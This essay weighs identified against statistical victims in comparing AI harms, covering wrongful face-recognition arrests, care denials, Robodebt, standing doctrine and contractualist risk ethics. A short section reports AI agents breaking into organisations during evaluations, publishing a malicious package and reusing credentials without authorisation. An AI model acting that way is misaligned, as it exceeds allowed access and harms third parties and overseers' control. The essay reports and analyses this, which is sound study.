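# Identified Victims and Statistical Lives in Comparing AI Harms

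## Identified victims and statistical lives

An identified victim is a particular person known to be suffering harm, or to face harm unless somebody steps in. A statistical victim is someone who will suffer harm, or probably will, though nobody can say who it is. Since the 1960s, economists and philosophers have argued, mostly about medicine, road safety and pollution, over whether this difference should affect whom we help, and AI raises the same problem.

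Suppose the police arrest a man because face-recognition software wrongly matched him with a photograph of a suspect. He has a name, and anyone who wants to help him knows where he is. Now suppose that researchers tell a whole population that advanced AI has a small chance of causing a catastrophe in which many of them would die. Nobody can identify a particular person who will die in it, and perhaps no one will. A government with limited money and attention could spend them on preventing false arrests and making amends to the man, or on lowering the chance of the catastrophe. Many people feel that the man comes first. They may be right, but the two cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences produce the feeling.

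### Schelling's distinction

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the contrast its usual terms in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Its best-known passage, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, begins, "There is a distinction between an individual life and a statistical life." Schelling then imagines a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that won't cure her but will prolong her life by some months, until Christmas. Many strangers send small change. But if people hear that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals will get worse and preventable deaths will rise slightly, hardly anyone cries or writes a cheque.

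Schelling wanted to know how to price safety, a question that had already come up in military planning. According to *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013), a 1950 study by the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, recommended bombing the Soviet Union with large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, partly because the analysts had given no weight to the crews' lives. The Air Force, many of whose commanders had been pilots, was furious. In 1963, Schelling's student Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, inferred from what the Air Force would spend on an escape capsule for one bomber that it valued a pilot's life at no less than $1.17 million to $9 million.

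Carlson had taken the commander's point of view, from which a safety measure saves some number of lives. Schelling took the point of view of the people at risk. He asked what it is worth to make "statistical death" less frequent, and to whom, but declined to say what a human life is worth. His answer was "to the people who may die", and for each of them the measure only lowers the probability of dying. In Banzhaf's example, cleaner air in a city of a million people cuts everyone's risk of early death by one in 500,000. The city can expect two fewer deaths, while each resident's risk falls by 0.0002 percentage points.

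This is the basis for the value of a statistical life, which governments use to price safety. It is the money people would give up for a small cut in risk, divided by the size of the cut. Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* gives the standard arithmetic: if 10,000 people each escape a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, that counts as one statistical life saved. If each of them would pay $500 to escape the risk, the value of a statistical life is $5 million. The phrase makes it easy to forget that a particular person dies when the money goes elsewhere. In Project Syndicate's *Economizing Life and Death*, Weyma Lübbe asks her readers whether they have ever sat at the deathbed of a statistical life, and tells them that if they have sat at any deathbed, it may well have been one.

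### Five differences

The arrested man has a name and his harm is certain, whereas the possible victims of an AI catastrophe are unnamed and may turn out not to exist. He bears all of his harm, while they share the risk with everyone else. He is alive now and somebody has wronged him, while they include people not yet born and are so far only in danger. An argument that he has the stronger claim could rest on any one of these differences, and each can occur without the others.

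A victim can be identified without being named, and knowing people's names does not make the harm to them certain. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, gives as examples of identified victims Terry Q., who lies injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner, and Jessica McClure, the child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations. But he adds that we need not know the names, and that a very minimal form of identification will do. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines that you know the names of eight million New Yorkers and a hundred Texans. There is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all the New Yorkers will die, while the Texans are certain to die.

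A group can be certain to suffer a harm even when no particular member is. If a lottery must kill one of a thousand players, one death is certain, yet each player will very probably live.

Risks also differ in how concentrated they are. If ten divers each have an even chance of drowning, the expected number of deaths is five. It is also five if a million residents each face a five-in-a-million risk of death. Each diver is in far more danger than each resident, and publishing everyone's names would not change that.

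When a harm occurs is a separate question from how likely it is or how many people it affects. If someone buries poison that will kill the first family to dig a well there, two hundred years from now, the harm is nearly certain and the victims are few, but none of them is alive yet. AI catastrophe is often called a "long-term" risk, which suggests that its victims, too, are not yet born. Häggström (2024) argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the label is misleading, since many leading experts believe the decisive developments may come this decade. If they are right, a great many of the people at risk are already alive.

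Finally, two patients may lie in the same ward with the same food poisoning, one because a butcher knowingly sold her bad meat and the other because he ate something he had left out overnight. They are equally identifiable and equally ill, but only she has a claim against the butcher. Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, lists feeding someone contaminated meat among his routine examples of doing wrong and thereby wronging a particular person. Lewinsohn (2024), in *‘I didn’t know it was you’*, starts from the special powers and entitlements that law and morality give to the victims of wrongful conduct. The arrested man has a claim of this kind, a claim to redress for a past harm. Rescue saves a known person from present danger, and prevention lowers the chance of future harm. A strong claim to redress doesn't settle who should come first in a choice between rescue and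 prevention. People can also be wronged without being identified. A factory that illegally dumps solvent in a river wrongs whoever falls ill from it, even if no doctor ever works out which cases it caused.

### One person against a million

An example illustrates the remaining terms. Ruth will die unless the government helps her, and a million other people each face a five-in-a-million risk of death. The government can save Ruth or remove the risk to the others, but not both. The *expected deaths* from a choice are found by multiplying the number of deaths in each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Saving Ruth leaves 1,000,000 × 0.000005 = 5 expected deaths, while removing the risk leaves one.

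A *claim* is a person's moral reason to be helped or spared, and it gets stronger the more that person stands to lose. *Aggregation* means adding up people's claims, so that many smaller ones can outweigh a larger one. Anyone who aggregates without limit compares five lives with one and protects the million people.

Aggregating without limit has a problem, though, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon illustrated with a case that Steuwer (2021) retells in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. With enough viewers, their combined irritation would outweigh his pain and he would be left there, which most people find absurd. *Partial aggregation* is the view that many claims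 can together outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough compared with it. In Francis's summary, lost limbs can outweigh a death, but headaches can't.

Scanlon's own theory, *contractualism*, is stricter. An act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject, and we test a principle by comparing people's objections one at a time. On the simplest reading, the strongest individual objection prevails, however many people have weaker objections to the alternative.

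To apply partial aggregation or contractualism to Ruth's case, we need to know how strong a claim each of the million has. The *ex ante* view judges a choice by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Each of the million then has a claim against only a five-in-a-million chance of dying. This is so slight beside Ruth's certain death that both theories ignore it and favour saving her. The *ex post* view judges a choice by the harms people would end up suffering. Suppose five of the million would die. Each of the five has as much to lose as Ruth, so partial aggregation counts their claims and favours the million. A contractualist who refuses to add claims together finds a death on each side and needs some further reason to choose.

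### When nobody can say who the victim is

The earlier assumption that five people will die was a large one, because five expected deaths can come about in quite different ways. Steuwer sets out a sequence of cases, devised by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, that shows how. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States. The government can stop it either by a method that will make one man, Bob Johnson of Boca Raton, lose a leg, or by a method that endangers forty million Californians. In Dust, a dust cloud will kill exactly one Californian, who has a particular genetic predisposition. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will randomly pick the one Californian who dies. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing.

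In Dust, it is already settled who will die, but we don't know who that is. Philosophers call such victims "doomed". The victim in Wheel is "luckless", meaning that somebody will die but there is no fact about who until the wheel stops. In Guns there may be no victim at all. Steuwer puts the chance of at least one death at 63 percent, of at least two at 26 percent and of at least three at 8 percent.

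Ruth's million people could be in any of these positions. Five of them may carry a fatal gene, or a draw may pick exactly five. Each may run a separate risk, in which case there is a little under a 1 percent chance that nobody dies. Or the risk may be *correlated*, which means that it strikes many people together or not at all. If a single event has a five-in-a-million chance of killing all of them, the expected deaths are still five and each person's risk is the same, but there is a 99.9995 percent chance that everyone survives. The AI catastrophe that worries researchers is a correlated risk like this, whatever its true probability.

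For each version, the table gives the strongest claim that anyone among the million could make, as a share of Ruth's claim. The ex post column discounts the claim of "whoever is worst off" by the chance that nobody is harmed, as Steuwer thinks ex post contractualists should.

| How the risk works | Chance that anyone dies | Strongest claim, ex ante | Strongest claim, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people carry a fatal gene | 100% | 5 in a million (full, for Steuwer) | Full |
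| A draw picks exactly five | 100% | 5 in a million | Full |
| Each person runs a separate risk | 99.3% | 5 in a million | 99.3% of full |
| One event kills everyone or no one | 0.0005% | 5 in a million | 5 in a million |

Steuwer's exception in the top row rests on treating chance as a real feature of the world. The carrier of the gene is a definite person before anyone decides, and releasing the dust is certain to kill her, so she has a full objection even ex ante. No one is in that position before a fair draw. Steuwer therefore accepts that in Wheel the government may endanger the Californians to save Bob Johnson's leg, whereas Otsuka's intuition is that it should protect them, as in Dust.

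Some contractualists would instead give the unknown victim a full claim when, and only when, someone is sure to die. Steuwer replies that this certainty is too easy to remove. If the draw included a tiny chance that the machine jams and kills nobody, a death would no longer be guaranteed, though nothing that matters morally would seem to have changed.

The bottom row is a problem for anyone who hoped the ex post view would give more weight to the victims of a catastrophe. When the risk is correlated and improbable, the usual versions of both the ex ante and ex post views discount the claim of each person at risk to almost nothing, and so support saving Ruth. Francis makes this point about the New Yorkers and rejects both verdicts, arguing that a small risk of death should remain relevant even when compared with a certain death.

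### Present harms against extinction

The public dispute about AI was cruder. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among others, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The law professor Ryan Calo answered that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, corrupting information and using up natural resources, and that attention belonged with harms that "are actually happening". A *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Hinton said that bias and discrimination needed urgent action, but that digital minds replacing our own were the more serious threat. Häggström, who sympathises with the safety side, found that calls for the other camp to step back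 came overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms. He also cites two early studies which suggest that attention to extinction did not draw attention away from present harms. One found that present harms gained attention and resources over the rest of 2023, though it could not establish the cause. In the other, an experiment, people who first read about catastrophic risk showed more support for dealing with present harms.

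Some replies to the statement amounted to saying that extinction is improbable, a claim that better evidence about AI could in principle confirm or refute. Others implied that people already suffering have first call on our help, which no forecast can settle. Suppose everyone agreed on the probabilities, and the people being compared were all alive, faced the same chance of the same harm, and had been wronged by nobody. Would Ruth still have a stronger claim to help simply because we know who she is?

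## Which AI harms have identified victims

Few people harmed by AI systems are in Ruth's position. Ruth will die without help, and the government can still save her. Most of the AI victims whose names we know have already lost their liberty, medical cover or money, and now want redress. Campaigners who take up their cases usually also call for new rules, which would protect other people. To see how much of the argument about present AI harms concerns identified victims, we have to separate redress, rescue and prevention in these cases.

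### Arrests after a false face match

Police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 at his home near Detroit, in front of his wife and young daughters. According to the Metro Times, face-recognition software had wrongly linked him to the 2018 theft of watches from a shop, and the evidence came from two blurry surveillance photos. He spent 30 hours in an overcrowded detention centre, where he had to sleep on a cement floor.

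Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most like it. If the database has no photograph of the culprit, every result is wrong. Asking an eyewitness to confirm the match helps less than one would expect, because the software returned the innocent man for his resemblance to the culprit. The police then build a photo line-up by adding pictures of people who resemble *him*, so his face is likely to be the closest to the culprit's in the line-up. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes a lawsuit in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that represents several of the victims, makes this argument.

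The Reason article is about Jalil Richardson. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car that turned out to be stolen, and investigators ran footage of the seller through software that flagged Richardson as an 85 percent match. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work at the time of the sale. The investigators then used a photo line-up, and Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 more in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor.

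Anyone could have rescued Richardson during those 86 days by checking the time cards against the date of the sale. Reason magazine reported his case the month after his release. We usually learn the names of these victims from a lawsuit or a news story, when it is too late to rescue them and only redress is possible.

By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people whom US police had arrested since 2019 after a bad match. Two months earlier it knew of 14, and one of its lawyers said there was no telling how many more there were, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026). So 15 is a minimum. Anyone missing from the list is a fixed but unknown victim, and some of them may not know themselves that software led the police to their door. (Whether such people have special claims is disputed among philosophers.)

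Kimberlee Williams, the woman in Davis Vanguard's report, is from Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland when police there accused her of withdrawing thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts. Someone on a national mailing list for police and private investigators had run a picture of the suspect through face-recognition software and sent back her name. She spent six months of 2021 in jail. In 2026 the ACLU wrote to three Maryland police departments on her behalf to demand redress in the form of an apology and an investigation into what went wrong. She also wants the police to stop relying on searches by outsiders, a preventive measure that can't undo her time in jail.

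Other cases are still in court. Police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota. She also spent six months in custody, and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the defendants say the arrest may have been a mistake but broke no law. The city admits that its police had no written policy on face recognition or in-house training in it.

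Alain Vizcay Osorio's case shows that a written policy may not be enough to prevent a wrongful arrest. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy already treated a face recognition match as a lead that could not establish identity on its own. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit and held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. The detective may still win at trial, but if other courts follow the judge's reasoning, it will also protect people with no connection to the case.

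### Whom the Detroit settlement protects

Robert Williams sued Detroit in April 2021. He alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving important facts out of the warrant application. He also alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The parties settled in June 2024. The city admitted no liability. It paid Williams $300,000, according to White (2024) in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

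The money compensates for past harm, while most of the rest of the agreement, which the parties attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), governs future police conduct. The police may search for a face only when investigating a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on any match. Nobody may request a warrant based only on a match and a line-up, because an arrest now requires further independent and reliable evidence. Each report of a match must carry a warning that the match does not positively identify anyone. The city also promised not to weaken these protections for four years.

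These rules would have spared Robert Williams, since the watch theft was shoplifting, which isn't on the list of crimes, but they came four years after his arrest. They protect Detroiters whom the software would otherwise have matched with somebody else's crime in 2025 or 2027. Nobody will ever know who these people are, because a person whom the police don't arrest has no reason to notice. People whom a rule saves from false arrest therefore remain statistical, whereas a person who is falsely arrested becomes an identified victim.

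Only the parties to the agreement can ask the court to enforce it, and the court's power to do so lasts until June 2028. If the police go back to arresting people on a match alone, Robert Williams can complain that they have broken the agreement, but the person arrested, who will almost certainly be someone else, would have to bring a separate suit.

One term of the agreement covers past cases other than his. The police had to audit every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which a face match led to an arrest or a warrant, and look for independent evidence behind each one. Where they find none, they must tell the prosecutor, who may pass the information on to the defence (ACLU, 2024). This is a search for fixed but unknown victims. If one of them is still in prison, the audit could lead to his release, and it could give someone who has already served a sentence grounds to seek redress.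 No other term in the agreement comes as close to helping people in Ruth's position.

A law that limits face recognition does nothing for the person already arrested. It lowers the risk for everyone else, which is small for most people and larger for those whom the software misidentifies more often. Laws that make insurers audit their software or employers test their hiring tools for bias also reduce future risk without helping the people already harmed. A legislator who chooses between a bill of this kind and a bill to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe is therefore choosing between two sets of statistical victims. She may still have good reason to prefer the first, since we know that false arrests happen and roughly how to prevent them, whereas the probability of a catastrophe is in dispute. But she can't justify her choice by pointing to an identified victim such as Robert Williams,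 because the bill would not help him.

Williams at first wanted just an apology and a change in police policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), and the settlement gave him only some of what he and the ACLU were hoping for. A person who has been wronged may reasonably feel that the wrongdoer hasn't made amends until it has stopped doing the same thing to others. If so, I think Williams is owed the new rules as well as the money, but by the Detroit police, who wronged him. This doesn't give him a claim on a national legislature's budget for AI safety.

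Identified victims also prompt preventive measures. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the Detroit police chief announced new limits on face recognition in August 2023, while Williams's suit was still running, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said the police had wrongly charged her with carjacking. Without her complaint, the limits that protect statistical victims might have come later.

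### Care cut short and debts that nobody owed

In 2022, helping Gene Lokken would have been closer to a rescue. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. According to a complaint that his estate and others filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care after 19 days of physical therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more. His family paid around $150,000 for his care over the next year, until he died. The plaintiffs say the insurer relied on nH Predict, a tool that uses earlier patients' records to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They also say more than 90 percent of challenged denials are overturned, but only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool to decide on coverage.

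The 90 percent figure doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, because the few patients who appeal probably include many of those with the strongest cases. The other denials may be sounder on average. Even if only a small share of the unappealed denials were mistaken, most of the wronged patients would be people who never appealed and whom no court has heard of. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, lists the affair as a single incident.

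In February 2025 the judge threw out most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two go forward because the insurer had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage. If the plaintiffs win, Lokken's estate will receive redress. Lokken himself could have been rescued only while he was in the nursing home, by an appeal decided quickly enough. Presumably some patients are in that position today, and a faster appeal would serve them better than a judgment years from now. A ban on using such tools to cut off care would help patients who haven't yet fallen.

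Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people with much simpler technology. It involved no machine learning, though people often cite it as an AI scandal. From 2015 the government compared the income benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$13,000, or A$500 for each of 26 fortnights. The system therefore assumed she had earned A$500 a fortnight while she was out of work, and the government billed her for benefits she had been fully entitled to.

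In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had asserted unlawful debts of at least A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation and costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, which reported in July 2023, examined the suicides of two young men whose mothers gave evidence. Holmes was confident that there were other such deaths, but nobody can name those victims.

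It took lawsuits by named people to end the scheme. Madeleine Masterton went to court first, and the government recalculated her debt to zero, which left little for a judge to decide. Deanna Amato sued next, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it had had no legal basis for her debt. Masterton's experience shows a weakness of working case by case, because a government can satisfy one identified claimant at little cost and go on billing hundreds of thousands of people who haven't sued. Stopping the collections rescued the people who were still paying, and they were identified victims in the fullest sense, since the government had all of their names and addresses on file.

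In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often because of minor paperwork errors. From 2013, officials used a self-learning model to score the risk that an application was wrong, and Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* criticised its use of nationality as a risk factor. But the model only chose whom officials would examine. The demand for full repayment came from how the authority and the courts interpreted the law, so even a perfect model would have left families with ruinous bills for small mistakes.

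A parliamentary inquiry published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The state offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents. For those still pursued by bailiffs, it suspended debt collection and paid off some private creditors. The state has since set up a public register of government algorithms for the benefit of people whom a future system might misjudge.

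### Why courts see the injured first

All these cases became public partly through litigation. To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have *standing*, which means showing an injury that is concrete, affects her in particular, and has either happened or is about to happen.

The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, sold a product that compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his name matched one on the list. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained the same kind of alert. TransUnion had sent the files of 1,853 of them to outside businesses, and the Court allowed these people to claim damages. It had not sent out the other 6,332 files during the period the suit covered,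 and the Court held by five votes to four that the people in this group had suffered no concrete harm. Justice Kavanaugh compared the alerts in their files to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a drawer. He wrote that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk might justify an order to stop the practice, but that a risk that never came true was no basis for damages.

All 6,332 of those people were identified, since TransUnion had their names in its files. So the majority cared about whether the harm had happened, not whether anyone could say who had been harmed. A harm that has already happened has nearly always happened to somebody we can find, so courts end up hearing from identified victims even when the rule they apply does not require identification.

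In an earlier case, *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Sierra Club and other environmental groups challenged rules on timber sales in national forests. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the rules were very likely to harm some of the Sierra Club's more than 700,000 members. Justice Scalia, for the majority, replied that a statistical probability of harm was not enough and that the group had to name a member whom the rules would harm. Under the majority's test, Ruth could sue, but the million people whose combined risk amounts to five expected deaths might have to wait until one of them fell ill.

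I. Glenn Cohen's chapter on US civil litigation, in the 2015 volume *Identified versus Statistical Lives*, discusses standing together with ripeness and the class action. Under the ripeness doctrine, judges decline to hear a dispute that still depends on events that may never happen. The class action instead widens access to the courts by letting a few named plaintiffs sue for many others, as Ramirez did and as Lokken's estate hopes to. Those others can include people who would never have hired a lawyer, but they too need an injury, so someone who will be falsely matched in 2030 can't join a class today.

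A citizen who sued an AI company for raising the risk of human extinction would very probably lose before a judge had looked at the evidence, because she would share the danger with the whole population and the harm would depend on a long chain of future events. She could still have a moral claim, since judges turn such cases away for reasons specific to courts, such as the worry that they would otherwise be making policy. Legislatures and regulators can act without an identified injured person, and they usually do when they limit a pollutant.

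### What the incident records contain

Identified victims are prominent in court, but the most detailed material on how common they are among AI harms in general comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and matched 1,901 of them to the risk disclosures that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Language models did most of the classification. A human coder who checked 100 incidents agreed closely with the main model, though the two models agreed less well on who had suffered the harm than on what type of risk had caused it.

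The paper's instructions distinguish records that name the harmed party, describe it without naming it, or leave it unknown. This is close to the distinction we need, but a party that is only described can also be identified, such as a particular student whose name the newspapers left out. The paper gives no totals for the three labels, so we can't tell from it what share of AI incidents has a known victim.

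*AI Harmonics* (2025) compared several AI incident databases and found that many record little about who was affected. One collection of legal cases, for example, concentrates on the litigation and the questions of law. The databases also depend on the press, so they probably miss harm to people whom journalists overlook. One of the three that Allmendinger's team used, a monitor run by the OECD, also collects reports of *hazards*, events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't done so. The team screened these out because an incident is usually defined as harm that has already happened. Anyone who judges the importance of AI risks by counting incidents therefore leaves out possible catastrophes, however probable they are.

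The study does report how companies' disclosures vary with the kind of victim. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk to investors, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. The company had done neither in 41 percent of cases where the harm fell on an individual or an organisation, 53 percent where it fell on a group, and 78 percent where it fell on society as a whole. For what they call *social system harms*, such as disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power, the share was 98 percent.

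Their explanation resembles the argument about standing. Harm to the public rarely gives anyone a claim against the company, so it costs the company little, and investors don't need to hear about it. But a person whom a system has discriminated against can complain or sue.

The lack of an individual victim can't fully explain why companies don't disclose harms. They almost never disclosed social system harms, even when the victim was a particular person or organisation. Fraud victims are often individuals who know exactly what they have lost, yet companies failed to disclose 42 percent of fraud incidents, partly, the researchers suggest, because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Disclosure seems to depend on whether somebody can make the company pay, and an identified victim with no legal claim can't. The researchers add that they saw only the disclosures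 and not the costs, and the sample leaves out companies that don't file with the commission, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

### AI agents that acted without permission

In 2026 the databases began to include incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security evaluations the company had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency. In one case a model published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude reportedly used credentials from it to get into more of that company's infrastructure, according to the AI Incident Database. In other incidents that year, agents accessed other companies' systems and a government portal without permission.

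The victims of these incidents were organisations that investigators could identify and notify, and nothing that happened to them was close to a catastrophe. The three organisations can ask for redress like anyone else. Until the package went online, though, nobody could have said which 15 systems would run it. The incidents still worry people who expect a catastrophe, because they involve software doing harmful things that nobody had authorised.

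## The case that identified people have stronger claims

In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models, replied that the harms of AI were already here and came from what companies and people chose to do with it. They listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. None of these harms has a particular victim, but all of them are under way and somebody is to blame for each.

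Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue mostly from probability in their *Noema* essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They say a rogue superintelligence could wipe us out and survive only if it no longer needed people to mine metals, run power stations and make chips. Automating the economy that far would take a long time, they argue, and people could see the danger and step in at each stage. They also argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, so a campaign against extinction takes attention from surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on work. The two early studies that Häggström cites suggest that attention did not shift in this way. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which we know can happen and on which we spend little.

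The strength of this argument depends on the accuracy of its estimate. Richards and colleagues accept this, since they offer the stages of automation as warning signs that would show when the risk had become urgent. Ruth's claim to be saved doesn't depend on such a forecast.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue mainly from justice. They object that many of the loudest warnings of extinction come from people whose companies profit from AI, and from a movement too narrow to speak for all humanity. They also argue that AI adds to the disadvantages of people who already have least. In one preliminary study they cite, GPT-4 suggested different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. The closest example to an identified person in their survey of present harms is a lawyer fined $5,000 for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had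 made up. They still want governments to take extinction seriously, alongside these harms and other threats such as nuclear war and drug-resistant infections.

We can test how much identification matters to these critics by changing one feature of a case at a time. Suppose a benefits agency's software has wrongly cut off 400 people, most of them from a poor minority, and a fire has destroyed the records identifying them. Gebru's and Jecker's arguments give us no reason to care less about these people than we would if we had their names. Now suppose we know the name of a man trapped by a rockfall that was nobody's fault. He badly needs help, but complaints about discrimination and corporate power don't apply to his case.

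The public argument rests on certainty and injustice, but harms to anonymous people can also be certain and unjust. Certainty and injustice are good reasons to act against false arrests and biased software. They don't show that being identified, or something that usually goes with it, gives a person a stronger claim, though some philosophers have tried to show this.

### Patients and people at risk

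Johann Frick's argument came out of a dispute about AIDS spending. Antiretroviral drugs keep patients alive, but the same money could often save more people if it were spent on preventing infections. In 2009 Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that all human lives have equal worth, so there is no sound moral basis for favouring the patients just because they are identified. After the drugs were found to protect healthy people from infection too, Macklin and Cowan (2012) argued in *Given Resource Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs* that patients should have priority.

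Frick disputes Brock and Wikler's conclusion in his chapter *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*. To illustrate the dispute with invented figures, suppose a health ministry can either keep 100 AIDS patients alive or pay for a campaign that would prevent 300 deaths among a million people at risk. If we count lives, the campaign is the better choice. But each patient will die without the drugs, while the campaign would lower each of the million people's risk of death by only 3 in 10,000. If we compare people one at a time and judge each claim by that person's prospects, every patient has a much stronger claim than any of the million.

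One objection to judging people by their prospects is that we know about 300 of them will die. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) answers it with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and an independent 0.1 percent chance of death. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does not work for 1,000 others, whose names we know.

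If life with a paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health, then on a ten-point scale vaccine 1 is worth 8 to one child, Ann, and vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her vaccine 2, and the same is true for every other child. We can therefore give them all vaccine 2 and tell each child, including those who die, that we did what was best for her at the time we chose. If we chose vaccine 3, we could not say this to the 1,000 named children. Vaccines 2 and 3 each lead to about 1,000 deaths, but Frick distinguishes between knowing that someone will die, as with vaccine 2, and there being someone whom we know will die, as with vaccine 3. He would choose vaccine 2 over vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 over vaccine 3.

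Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, finds the argument "very seductive" but thinks contractualists must reject it. In his main counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, 25 of thick glass and one of ordinary glass. You must let him fire either at the ordinary box, which will kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries that reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, Frick would have you save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If the villain fires at the ordinary box, each hostage has a 25-in-26 chance of escaping unhurt, a prospect worth about 9.62, against 9.52 if he fires at the others. On Frick's reasoning you should now let Zeta die, although the only thing that has changed is that you can't see her.

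Rüger makes a similar point with two vaccines, each of which will fail for a different group of 1,000 unidentified children. We have no reason to prefer either vaccine, so we pick one at random. Then we find the list of children for whom it will fail. By Frick's reasoning, we should switch to the other vaccine, sacrificing the other 1,000 children because we happen not to have found their list.

I think this objection shows that identification isn't decisive, but it doesn't refute all of Frick's view. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that a measure offering little to each person can prevent more deaths than one aimed at the few in greatest danger. We feel drawn both to saving the greater number and to saving those most at risk. John (2014) concludes in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism captures many, though perhaps not all, of our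 intuitions about such cases, and that it can't supply a complete ethics of risk.

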